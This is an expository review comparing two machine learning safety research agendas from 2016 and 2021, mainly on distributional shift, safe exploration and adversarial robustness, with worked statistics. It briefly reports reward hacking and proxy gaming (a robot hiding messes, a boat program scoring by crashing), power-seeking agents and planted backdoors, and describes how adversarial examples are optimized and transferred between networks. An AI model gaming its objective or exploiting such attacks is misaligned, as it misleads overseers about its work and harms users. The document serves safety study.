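# How the framing of robustness changed between the 2016 and 2021 machine learning safety agendas

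## The two agendas and the terms needed to compare them

Machine learning safety is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to prevent harm from systems that learn their behaviour from data. Much of it deals with robustness, a system's ability to keep working when conditions differ from those it learned in or when someone tries to make it fail. What researchers count as a robustness problem has changed, and two lists of open problems, published five years apart, show this change fairly directly.

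*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five problems, all about accidents. The word robustness appears in the name of one, robustness to distributional shift. Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Another problem is safe exploration, which is learning by trial and error without taking actions whose harm outweighs what the learner finds out. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists twelve problems under four headings. Robustness is now one of the headings, and it covers rare, extreme events and deliberate attacks. Problems about attackers are new in the 2021 paper, which has no problem named distributional shift or safe exploration.

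Both papers are research agendas that review earlier work and propose work for others to do. Neither presents new experiments. Readers need a few ideas from machine learning to follow their arguments.

### Learning from examples and learning by trial

In supervised learning, a model learns from training data, which are examples that pair an input with the right answer, such as a recording with its transcript. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its score on an objective function, a formula that measures how well the model is doing. For speech recognition, the score might be the share of words the model gets wrong. Developers hold back other examples, the test data, to find out how well the model does on inputs it has not seen.

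Test data usually come from the same source as training data, so a good test score is evidence that a model will do well on similar inputs, but only weak evidence about different ones. Dario Amodei gave an example from speech recognition in an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. A recognizer trained on clean recordings of unaccented American speech can come close to human accuracy on similar recordings but does terribly on accented or noisy ones.

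Statisticians describe a source of data by its distribution, which specifies how likely each possible input is. Amodei and colleagues write $p_0$ for the distribution that a model learns from and $p^*$ for the one it meets in use. Ordinary testing estimates how often the model errs on $p_0$. Developers would like to know how often it errs on $p^*$, but they typically have few or no examples from there with the right answers attached. (The paper calls $p^*$ the test distribution, which can confuse, since the test data that developers hold back normally come from $p_0$.)

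In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a program playing a game, learns by taking actions in an environment and receiving a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing, instead of being given the right answers. It gradually forms a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects more reward. Since the agent starts out knowing little, it has to explore by sometimes taking actions that look poor given what it knows, in order to learn what they do. One common method is to pick an action at random every so often. Conn records Amodei comparing the agent to a child who has never touched a stove and may burn someone even while learning in exactly the right way.

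A supervised model learns from examples that someone else collected, whereas an exploring agent's own actions determine what data it sees next. Exploration can therefore lead the agent into situations unlike any it has learned from, so the two 2016 problems, though listed separately, sometimes overlap in practice.

### Average-case and worst-case performance

Both kinds of learning ordinarily aim at a good average. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the right answer and $\ell$ for the penalty on a wrong one. Supervised training tries to make the expected penalty small:

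$$E_{(x,y)\sim p_0}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

A worst-case standard looks at the largest penalty anywhere in some set $S$ of possible inputs:

$$\max_{(x,y)\in S} \ell(f(x),y)$$

A model can perform very well on average and very badly in the worst case. Suppose an image classifier is right on 9,900 of 10,000 photographs and wrong on 100. If the photographs arrive at random, a user will see a mistake about once in a hundred tries. Someone who has found one of the 100 errors and can choose the photograph will see the same classifier fail every time.

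The same gap appears in reinforcement learning. A drone might have a choice of two policies. One earns 10 points on every flight. The other earns 12 points on 99 flights out of 100 and loses 100 points in a crash on the remaining flight. The riskier policy has the higher average, 10.88 points, so an agent that maximizes expected reward will choose it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions several standards that can favour the safer policy: optimizing the worst outcome, keeping the probability of a very bad outcome small, or penalizing variation between outcomes.

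A worst-case standard has no definite meaning until someone specifies what $S$ contains. If $S$ contains every conceivable input, probably no useful system passes. If it contains only tiny alterations of familiar photographs, a system may pass and still fail in ways that matter. Bad inputs can also arise in different ways. One may be a rare event that nobody planned, or somebody may have searched for it. Hendrycks and colleagues treated these as separate robustness problems, though they thought work on the two might eventually merge.

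### The 2016 agenda: authors and readers

Six people wrote the 2016 agenda. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's artificial intelligence research groups. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford University, Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI. The paper came out on 21 June 2016, the date of OpenAI's announcement, *Concrete AI Safety Problems* (2016). Google announced it a day later.

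*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was written for other machine learning researchers, many of whom, according to OpenAI, had wondered how much safety research was possible at the time. Much of the public discussion had been about machines far more intelligent than people. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most of that discussion hypothetical and speculative and argued for grounding the concerns in real machine learning research. The paper therefore presents problems "ready for experimentation today" and ends its discussion of each with possible experiments.

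In the interview that Conn published, Amodei said he had found useful technical work on safety, but it was scattered across literatures that rarely referred to one another, and much of it predated the recent advances in neural networks. He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines smarter than humans. He found their work thought-provoking but wanted to focus on the systems that researchers were building then or would probably build in the next few years. The paper was meant to fill the gap between these two bodies of work.

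Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of a machine learning system. They sort accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have specified the wrong objective. The objective may be right but impractical to check often, for example when evaluating the system requires careful human judgement. Or the objective may be fine but the system may learn badly because the data were limited or poorly chosen, or the model was too simple. Safe exploration and distributional shift both belong to this last group.

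Of the five problems in the 2016 agenda, two already had a sizable body of research, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" devotes much of its discussion of these two, safe exploration and distributional shift, to reviewing it. Its discussions of side effects and reward hacking are more exploratory because there was less earlier work to review. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the designer wanted. A comparison with the 2021 agenda therefore starts from uneven material, because some of the 2016 problems were established research topics while others were still being defined.

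### The 2021 agenda: authors, readers and versions

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) has four authors, two of whom, Schulman and Steinhardt, had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). Schulman was still at OpenAI, and Steinhardt had moved from Stanford to Berkeley. The other two were Dan Hendrycks, also at Berkeley, and Nicholas Carlini, at Google. Because of this overlap, the 2021 paper is partly a revision by people who wrote the earlier agenda, and the two papers are not independent surveys of the field.

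The two agendas differed less in their intended readers than in their subject. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that they expected most of their readers to be "technical ML researchers", and they presented their problems as ready for research, as the 2016 agenda had. They also had newcomers in mind, and included an appendix that rates each problem by its importance, how little attention it gets and how much progress researchers could expect.

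"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) has a much wider scope than "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which covers only accidents. The 2021 paper defines its field as machine learning research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". The long tail consists of the many situations that are each rare but together matter. This definition is broad enough to include risks from attackers, from people who misuse a system that works as designed, and from institutions that make bad decisions about a system.

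| Agenda | Group | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Wrong objective | Avoiding negative side effects; avoiding reward hacking |
| 2016 | Objective too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight |
| 2016 | Trouble in learning | Safe exploration; robustness to distributional shift |
| 2021 | Robustness | Black Swans and tail risks; adversarial robustness |
| 2021 | Monitoring | Anomaly detection; representative model outputs; hidden model functionality |
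| 2021 | Alignment | Value learning; translating values into action; proxy gaming; value clarification; unintended consequences |
| 2021 | Systemic safety (first called external safety) | Machine learning for cybersecurity; informed decision making |

Scalable oversight is the problem of getting good behaviour from a system whose work people can check only occasionally. Black Swans are extreme events that nobody foresaw. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep working correctly when someone, or another optimizing system, searches for inputs that cause errors. Representative outputs give people an accurate picture of the information a model has and how certain its answers should be. Hidden functionality includes abilities that a model's makers did not know it had, as well as backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a chosen trigger.

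The 2016 paper also groups problems by the cause of a failure, while the 2021 paper groups them by what a line of research does about a hazard. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the 2021 groups with a wet floor. Robustness corresponds to being young and sturdy enough to survive a fall, monitoring to heeding the warning sign, and systemic safety to drying the floor with a fan. Alignment, which is not part of the example, makes the system itself less hazardous. The same cause of failure can appear in more than one of the 2021 groups, since researchers can try both to withstand it and to detect it.

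Anyone quoting the 2021 agenda has to say which version they mean. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, has five versions, posted on 28 September, 30 October and 25 December 2021, and 29 April and 16 June 2022. The abstract in the December version describes alignment as "steering ML systems" and calls the fourth category "External Safety", although the appendix tables already use "Systemic Safety". The abstract on the posting page, which dates from the June 2022 revision, uses "Systemic Safety" and describes alignment as "reducing inherent model hazards". The later text of the paper itself also uses "Systemic Safety", but it keeps "steering ML systems" instead of adopting the new description of alignment.

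These differences matter mainly for the third and fourth categories. Robustness is "withstanding hazards" in both the December abstract and the later one, and the robustness section's argument is the same in both texts.

### When a problem counts as kept or dropped

Hendrycks and colleagues called their paper a "revised and expanded collection of concrete problems" and said they had focused on those that remained unsolved. They also said that safety researchers had discarded some earlier problems, but did not name them. So the absence of a 2016 heading in 2021 does not by itself show whether the authors thought the problem was solved, gave up on it or moved it elsewhere.

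The two agendas can't be compared by their terms alone. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that covers up messes so as not to see them, and calls this reward hacking. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) describes a boat-racing program that got a high score by going the wrong way and colliding with other boats, and calls the same kind of failure proxy gaming. Both papers use the term "robustness", but it covers much more in the later one.

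Comparing the problems by content is safer than comparing them by name. A 2016 problem counts as kept if a 2021 problem describes the same failure and asks for the same kind of work. It counts as divided if its parts reappear under two or more 2021 problems, as merged if a single 2021 problem combines it with something that was previously separate, and as dropped if no 2021 problem covers it. A 2021 problem counts as added if none of the five 2016 problems covered it. A passing mention in either agenda does not count as coverage. For example, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" includes a line on security in its closing list of related topics, but attackers are not among its five problems.

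The rule still leaves room for judgement. A 2016 problem can be divided and also lose a part, and people can reasonably disagree about when two failures are the same. In 2016, "negative side effects" meant things like a robot knocking over a vase on its way across a room. The 2021 problem of "unintended consequences" includes that sort of damage, but also websites that addict their users and agents that come to seek power. Readers might call this either the old problem widened or a new problem that includes the old one. The totals are even less informative. Going from five problems to twelve need not mean that the subject more than doubled, because a single 2016 problem could cover material that is spread over several in the 2021 agenda.

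## 2016: Distributional shift and safe exploration as accidents of learning

Amodei and colleagues illustrate their three sources of accidents with an imaginary cleaning robot in an office. Which of the three an accident falls under depends largely on what would have prevented it.

Better learning does not always help. If the robot knocks over a vase because nothing in its objective concerns vases, no amount of practice will change this, and the designer has to change the objective. When people can't check every decision, the robot has to generalize from a few answers and may do so badly. For example, it should throw away candy wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody would want it to ask everyone in the office about every object it finds.

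The remaining accidents happen even though the objective is right. In a failure of safe exploration, the robot may put a wet mop in a socket because it has not yet learned what will happen, even if its objective heavily penalizes electrical damage. Distributional shift can cause an accident when the robot learns to clean in an office and then uses the same strategies on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

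Exploration accidents can be hard to distinguish from the other problems. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, applied the 2016 scheme to programs that improve through mutation and selection, and pointed out that an agent that learns only from its own experience has to break a vase to learn that breaking vases is penalized. So a broken vase counts as a side effect if the designer left vases out of the objective, and as an exploration accident if the designer included them but the agent had not learned this yet.

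The agenda's abstract describes this last group as "undesirable behavior during the learning process". That fits exploration better than it fits shift, since a speech recognizer may have finished learning long before it meets an accent it can't handle. What the two problems share is that the system lacks information it needs and acts anyway. An exploring agent seeks out unfamiliar situations because that is how it learns, while a shift brings them to a system that was not looking for them. Nobody is trying to cause the error in either case. (Inputs built to fool a model come up elsewhere in the agenda, mainly under reward hacking.)

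### What a system should do under distributional shift

Amodei and colleagues considered a model that is trained on one distribution, $p_0$, and then applied to another, $p^*$. They wanted the model to often perform well on $p^*$, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or request human help.

A model can meet either part without the other. Suppose a speech recognizer gets 60% of the words wrong in a noisy room but reports only 40% confidence in its transcripts. It performs badly, but a user can tell, because the recognizer is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A recognizer that gets 10% of the words wrong and always reports complete confidence is far more accurate, but gives no warning of its mistakes.

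Much of the agenda's concern is that learned systems can fail without giving any warning. Some of its authors had seen speech systems do very badly on noisy recordings while remaining highly confident. A medical classifier might give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody reviews the case. An agent that manages a power grid might wrongly conclude that a region is short of power, and overload it. The cleaning robot might try to wash office pets with soap because it has never seen pets before. Safety checks that rely on learned components can fail in the same way. If a robot uses its vision system to check that its route is clear, the check won't protect it when the vision system fails.

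### Reweighting the training data

With few or no labelled examples from $p^*$, developers can estimate errors there only by assuming that something stays the same. The most common assumption is covariate shift, which allows the mix of inputs to change but holds fixed the relationship between an input and its right answer:

$$p_0(y\mid x) = p^*(y\mid x)$$

*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates covariate shift with two hospitals whose patients differ in age or background, though the same symptoms point to the same disease at both.

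Under this assumption, developers can estimate the error on $p^*$ from old data by counting some examples more heavily than others. Write $e(x)$ for the model's average penalty on input $x$. Then

$$\sum_x p^*(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x p_0(x)\,\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,e(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, with each example weighted by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. Statisticians call this importance weighting. It requires the covariate shift assumption because $e(x)$ must be the same under $p_0$ and $p^*$.

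Suppose the cleaning robot learns mostly in offices and then goes to work mostly in factories:

| Place | Share of training inputs | Share of inputs in use | Error rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 90% | 10% | 2% | 0.111 |
| Factory | 10% | 90% | 30% | 9 |

Suppose a model has an error rate of 2% in offices and 30% in factories, and that offices make up 90% of its training data but only 10% of the cases it meets in use. Testing on data like the training data gives an error of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%. In use, the error is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 30%, or 27.2%. If developers multiply the error on each office example by 0.111 and on each factory example by 9 before averaging, they recover the 27.2% without collecting new labels. They can also retrain the model with the same weights so that it does better in factories.

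The estimate is much less precise than the number of examples suggests, because it depends almost entirely on the few from factories. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, study a standard measure of this loss. In terms of the number of examples, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

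For 1,000 training examples, 900 from offices and 100 from factories, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 8,111, which gives an effective sample size of about 123. The reweighted estimate is typically off by about 4 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 for an estimate from 1,000 labelled examples collected while the system is in use.

Precision falls quickly as the two distributions become less alike. If only 1% of the training examples came from factories, the same 1,000 examples would give about as much precision as 12 drawn from the conditions of use. If none did, the method would fail, because calculating the factory weight would require dividing by zero and the office examples could only be used to estimate the 2% office error. Importance weighting works only if every kind of input the system meets in use could also have appeared in training, which is not the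 case when a robot encounters a pet for the first time.

Amodei and colleagues describe the limitation as one of variance, which they say is very large or even infinite unless $p_0$ and $p^*$ are close. The two distributions are less likely to be close when inputs have many features. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding a feature never raises the effective share of a very large sample. If twenty independent features would each leave an effective share of 90% alone, together they leave about 12%. A photograph or a sound recording has thousands of features, although they are far from independent.

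Statisticians had partial remedies before 2016. One is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, an approach that *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) traces to work from 2007. In the robot example, taking square roots changes the weights to 1/3 and 3 and raises the effective sample size from 123 to 360. But the estimated error, after dividing by the total weight, falls to 16%, well below the true 27.2%. The best power depends on things developers usually don't know, such as how severe the shift is.

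The weights are also a problem because developers normally have to estimate them. According to Liu and colleagues, much of the existing theory assumes that the weights either have an upper limit or are known exactly, and both assumptions often fail in practice. Their own method compares $p^*$ with a mixture of the two distributions, which keeps the ratio bounded, then caps the result and converts it back into ordinary weights. So ten years after the agenda, importance weighting was still widely used, and statisticians were still working on the difficulty the agenda had described.

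### Why nobody can test the assumption

Developers can detect imprecision by calculating the effective sample size, but they may see no sign that the covariate shift assumption is false. To check the assumption, they would need the right answers for the new inputs, and if they had enough of those, they would not need the assumption.

A variation on the hospital example shows how assuming covariate shift can lead to a wrong estimate of a model's accuracy. A model predicts a disease from a single test, calling a patient ill if the result is positive. At the first hospital, 10% of patients are ill, and the test is positive for 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. Out of 1,000 patients, 90 ill and 90 healthy ones test positive, so half of those who test positive are ill. At a second hospital, half of all tests come back positive. If covariate shift holds, half of those who test positive are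 still ill, and the model is right about roughly 74% of all patients. But the disease may instead be more common there, with the test working as before. In that case, half of all patients are ill and the model is right about 90% of them.

Test results alone cannot settle which of these is true. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) later proved more generally that nobody can estimate a model's accuracy on new unlabelled data without assumptions about the shift, and that no single method works for every kind of shift. The proof applies here too, since no method can estimate accuracy correctly for both kinds of shift without information about which one occurred.

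Amodei and colleagues were especially worried about untestable assumptions because they can lead to silent failures. In the hospital example, they discuss an alternative assumption, that the frequency of each answer changes but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Developers can partly test this. If 95% of tests at the second hospital came back positive, for instance, no mixture of ill and healthy patients could explain it, so the assumption would have to be wrong. But developers now have to model how the inputs arise, and such methods can do very badly when the model is wrong.

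Developers might also assume that their family of models can represent the true relationship. Covariate shift still has to hold, but a single model is then best under both distributions, so developers don't need to reweight the data and only have to allow for how limited it is. However, the true relationship is often too complicated for the family to represent. Using a very large neural network makes the assumption more plausible, but developers can only learn a relationship up to some level of complexity from finite data, and the true one may be more complex than that.

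### Assuming less about the data

The agenda seems more hopeful about partially specified models, in which developers make assumptions about some aspects of the data and leave the rest open. Its example is linear regression:

$$y = \langle w^*, x\rangle + v, \qquad \mathbb{E}[v\mid x]=0$$

Here $w^*$ is a list of coefficients, $\langle w^*, x\rangle$ is the weighted sum of the inputs, and $v$ is noise. The noise may follow any pattern as long as it averages zero at every input. This condition is enough to identify $w^*$, which minimizes the squared error even if the distribution of inputs changes. If cleaning time is proportional to floor area, a robot can learn the rate in small rooms and use it in large ones without knowing how the errors are distributed. Economists had developed many tools of this kind, but machine learning researchers had made little use of them. Amodei and colleagues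 wondered whether these tools would work beyond simple situations or would yield only very cautious predictions.

Unsupervised risk estimation uses unlabelled inputs to estimate how often a given model errs, without trying to model the data. In principle, this could work even when the new inputs look nothing like the old ones and the model cannot answer correctly, because the method would only need to report a high error rate.

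*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) showed one way to do this. The agenda, which Steinhardt co-wrote, cites the paper. The method needs an input that splits into three parts, or views, that are independent once the right answer is fixed. If predictions from all three views agree, they are probably right, and if they often disagree, some of them must be wrong.

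A simplified case with yes-or-no answers shows why three views are enough. Suppose the predictor for view $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, whichever answer is correct, and the predictors err independently. Write $A_{ij}$ for how often predictors $i$ and $j$ agree, which developers can count without any labels. A little algebra gives

$$2A_{ij}-1=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$$

and therefore

$$(2a_1-1)^2=\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

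If the agreement rates are 74% for the first and second predictors, 66% for the first and third, and 62% for the second and third, the right-hand side is 0.64. The first predictor is then right either 90% or 10% of the time.

Unlabelled data cannot rule out the second solution. Steinhardt and Liang imagine a model that learns to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1, after which people swap the meanings of the two symbols. The model's answers are then all wrong, even though the images look the same as before. Their method assumes the favourable solution, so using it requires some other reason to think the model is still right more often than wrong. With only two views, an exact estimate is impossible because there is one agreement rate for two unknown accuracies.

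Steinhardt and Liang trained a model on images of handwritten digits and then dimmed parts of the test images by increasing amounts. Their estimates of the model's error closely matched the true error at every level of dimming. They also retrained the model on the unlabelled test images. This made the model less accurate under mild dimming, but under heavy dimming it did about as well as a model trained on labelled images dimmed in the same way.

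These results show that the method works when its assumption holds, because the experimenters built every image to satisfy it. They combined three different pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. Real photographs don't come in three independent parts, and Steinhardt and Liang called the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. They left open whether the method would still work if the views were somewhat dependent.

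### Training on varied data and responding to a shift

A less theoretical approach is to train a model on many distributions and hope that if it performs well on all of them, it will also perform well on a new one. Amodei and colleagues reported that one of them had found this to work in speech recognition. The approach doesn't require an assumption about exactly what stays the same between distributions, but it offers little assurance that the model will work on a new one. They therefore wanted developers to test such models on data substantially different from anything in the training sets, and thought the models would probably still need a way to recognize inputs too new for a good prediction.

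A system that recognizes such an input still needs a way to respond. The natural choice is to ask a person, but a self-driving car has no time to ask, and when the output is complicated, such as the grammatical analysis of a sentence, it may be unclear which part to ask about. Control engineers had methods for falling back on a cautious policy, but the authors knew of no work that combined these methods with detecting unfamiliar inputs.

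An agent that can act has more options than a classifier for handling distributional shift. It can move closer to someone it can't hear, try a risky chemical reaction in a controlled setting first, or practise listening to accented speech. Reinforcement learning agents of the time did little of this, perhaps because their training environments rarely called for it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described this as an exciting and mostly unexplored problem. It also connects distributional shift to safe exploration, since an agent that gathers information to handle a shift is exploring and needs to do so safely.

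### Weaker contracts

In the agenda's terms, all these methods try to provide a contract. The term comes from software engineering, where a component's contract states what it will do and under what conditions. Most machine learning systems have only an implicit contract, that they will perform well if the data in use follow the same distribution as the training data. Developers can seldom check that condition, and it rarely holds.

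Amodei and colleagues wanted "weaker contracts", meaning ones with less demanding conditions. With a partially specified model, for example, the training and test distributions have to match only in the respects that the model describes. Reachability analysis, a technique from control engineering, also provides a weaker contract, under which a system pursues performance only while a known cautious policy could still return it to a safe region. Developers might also alter a trained model until certain safety properties hold.

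Steinhardt and Liang also call the usual contract "weak", but by this they mean that it guarantees little. Their own result guarantees that the estimated error will be close to the true error whenever the three-view assumption holds, even if the training and test data are very different. It does not guarantee that the error will be low, so it helps with the second part of the agenda's goal but not the first.

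### Why ordinary exploration is dangerous

Safe exploration had a larger literature than distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues call it "arguably the most studied" of their five problems, and they refer readers to two surveys instead of reviewing the work in detail.

The danger comes partly from how standard methods explore. Suppose the cleaning robot acts at random once in every hundred steps, and one of its twenty possible actions is to put a wet mop in a socket. It will then do this about once in 2,000 steps, and is more than 99% likely to do it within 10,000 steps. Another method, optimistic exploration, treats untried actions as if they would bring high rewards, so a robot using it will try the socket on purpose.

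More sophisticated exploration may be more dangerous than random exploration. A helicopter's random movements may partly cancel out, but they won't if it commits to flying low for a minute to see what happens. In a video game the worst outcome is a lost life, but a real helicopter can destroy itself or damage property, and a robot may get stuck.

Engineers in 2016 often dealt with the dangers of exploration by programming exceptions. A helicopter that came too close to the ground, for example, would ignore its learned policy and climb. This works well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. It is much less promising for an agent that runs a power grid or searches for survivors after a disaster. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still argues that an agent should often be able to predict danger from very little knowledge. Its example is someone who wants to learn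 about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. That person needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer.

### Six approaches to safe exploration

The agenda describes six lines of research on safe exploration. In the first, researchers change what the agent optimizes so that it gives more weight to rare disasters than an ordinary average does. These risk-sensitive criteria had not yet been tested with deep neural networks, though the agenda predicted that some would carry over. They also don't protect against a danger the agent has no evidence of. If a drone's policy leads to a crash on one flight in 100, an agent that has tried it 50 times has about a 60% chance of having seen no crash. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that many methods for limiting risk did so only for the finished policy,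 whereas safe exploration is concerned with damage done while the agent is still learning.

Expert demonstrations can replace some exploration. An agent that starts by imitating an expert behaves fairly well, and designers can limit how far it strays from that baseline. But experts mostly show what happens when things go right. An agent that makes a mistake no expert made is in a situation the demonstrations do not cover, which is a small distributional shift.

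Simulation moves the dangerous part of learning to a place where crashes cost nothing. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would always be necessary, because simulators leave things out. Held and colleagues studied this gap with a robot arm that had to swirl a full cup without spilling it. The arm learned in simulation and then continued learning on the real robot, whose joints turned out to have much more friction. The researchers limited the force of the arm's motors according to how often it tilted the cup too far:

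$$p_u \, T_{\text{lim}} \le D_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $p_u$ is the fraction of time steps with an unsafe tilt, $T_{\text{lim}}$ is the limit on motor torque and $D_{\text{safe}}$ is the damage that the researchers would accept. With $D_{\text{safe}}$ at 0.5, as in their simulated tests, an arm that tilts too far half the time may use at most 1 newton-metre. It may use the full 3 newton-metres only when the expected rate of unsafe tilts falls to one in six. Over five trials of about eight minutes each, the real robot spilled an average of 7.8 almonds with this method and 18.2 without torque limits. The method assumes that weaker movements do less damage. This is reasonable for a robot arm, but a robot that puts a mop in an electrical socket is dangerous even if it moves gently.

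Held and colleagues cited both safe exploration and distributional shift as relevant to their work. They also noted a problem with training a robot in an isolated room if it will later work near people. The absence of people makes the room safe for training, but it also makes the room different from the place where the robot will be used.

In bounded exploration, an agent may act freely inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable. For example, a quadcopter can experiment high above the ground because a person or another program will have time to rescue it. Researchers had developed versions that keep an agent among states it can return from, or that keep the probability of a very bad outcome low. However, bounded exploration requires knowing where the safe region is or having a model good enough to find it. If the region is small, the agent may never discover the best behaviour.

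Trusted-policy oversight tests each action instead of confining the agent to a fixed region. For example, the agent may dive towards the ground as long as a trusted policy could still pull out in time. This allows more actions than a fixed boundary does, but it requires a trustworthy policy and a model that correctly predicts what would happen if that policy took over.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea and combined it with simulation. The agent adds the harm it has done so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further harm if it takes its next action and a cautious policy then takes over. If its harm budget is 10 and it has used 6, it may take an action with an estimated further harm of 3, but if the estimate is 5, the cautious policy takes over at once. Meanwhile, the agent tries bolder behaviour in a simulation learned from its own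 data. In standard simulated tests and on real hardware, the method was safer and performed better than earlier methods.

Wendl and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, the agent stays within its budget throughout learning. The proof assumes, among other things, that the environment changes smoothly, with known limits on how fast, and that the cautious policy is safe. They write that methods with guarantees often struggle with complex tasks, while methods that can handle such tasks typically fail to stay safe during learning. The most studied of the five problems was therefore still far from solved in 2026.

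Human oversight, the last of the six, has the agent check with a person before doing anything that might be dangerous. But the agent may need to take too many exploratory actions, or take them too quickly, for a person to review. For oversight to be practical, the agent would have to judge for itself which actions are risky and find something safe to do while it waits for an answer, since a helicopter, for example, cannot simply stop.

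Apart from the risk-sensitive criteria, all of these approaches give the agent knowledge it did not gain by trial and error. Lehman argued that this may be unavoidable. To learn what is unsafe, an agent seems to need an accurate model of the world that identifies catastrophes, labelled data on everything that could cause one, or a supervisor who steps in. All three depend on people who know the domain well or are watching the agent. On this view, safe exploration is closely tied to scalable oversight, which the 2016 agenda lists under a different source of accidents. The tiger example suggests a more optimistic answer, because a little general knowledge may help a great deal. But few agents in 2016 had such knowledge, and they would still have needed a way to get it.

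### The experiments proposed in 2016

For distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues proposed training an advanced speech recognizer on one standard dataset and testing it on others, including noisy and accented speech. The recognizer would have to be well calibrated on the new speech, even if its transcriptions were poor, without getting worse on the original kind. This experiment would mainly test the second part of their goal, that a model should detect when it is performing badly.

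"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also called for models that could estimate their own performance on new distributions, or at least bound it. A single method that did this consistently for speech, computer vision and sentiment analysis would inspire more confidence than separate methods that each worked on one. The paper also proposed an environment in which an agent has to interpret speech as part of a larger task and decide what to do when it is unsure of its transcription.

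For safe exploration, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a collection of toy environments in which careless agents come to harm. Helicopter competitions and simulated Mars rovers already provided something similar, but an agent could do well in them by memorizing their particular hazards. The new environments would contain different kinds of hazards, both physical and abstract, with enough of a pattern that a clever agent could predict them. The eventual goal was a single agent design that could learn to avoid catastrophe in all of the environments.

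## 2016: Adversaries outside the list of five problems

None of the experiments that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 includes an attacker. In their introduction, they write that they "strongly support" work on security, privacy, fairness, economics and policy, but that their paper is about accidents. Near the end, they list security among six related problems that other researchers were studying, and describe it in one line as the question of what a malicious adversary can do to a machine learning system.

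The next line is about abuse, the use of machine learning to attack or harm people, which a footnote distinguishes from security. Security concerns attacks on a legitimate system, such as a criminal trying to fool a face recognition system. In abuse, the adversary controls the system that attacks, such as a "smart hacker" program that a criminal trains to break into websites. Robustness does not help against abuse, because the program is doing what its owner wants, and a more robust program might be more dangerous.

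An attack does not fit easily into the agenda's definition of an accident as unintended harm from poor design, because the attacker intends the harm. It also does not belong to any one of the agenda's three sources of accidents, since an attacker may act at any stage, for instance by corrupting the training data or altering inputs once the system is in use. Still, the definition could cover some attacks, because the designer of the face recognition system did not intend it to let the criminal through, and a system that fails after a tiny change to a photograph is arguably poorly designed. The agenda's choice of scope excludes such cases from the five problems more clearly than its definition of an accident does.

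They knew about attacks. The works they cite on security include a 2016 paper by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues on attacking deep learning systems, and one on adversarial crowdsourcing that Steinhardt co-wrote. They also thank Ian Goodfellow and Ilya Sutskever, two of the researchers who coined the term "adversarial examples".

### What researchers knew about adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or built to make a model err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make it give a different answer $l$ of their choosing:

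$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within the valid range. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it with an optimization algorithm. The algorithm worked on every network and image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

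Random changes did far less damage than adversarial ones. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. With random noise about 16 times larger, accuracy was still 51%, even though people could hardly read the digits.

Szegedy and colleagues also trained separate networks on two halves of the same dataset. They altered images to fool one network and enlarged the changes to a typical size of 0.1. The other network then misclassified 43% of these images, compared with 2.7% with random changes of the same size. This suggests that an attacker does not need access to a model to fool it. They can train their own model, find images that fool it, and try those images on the target.

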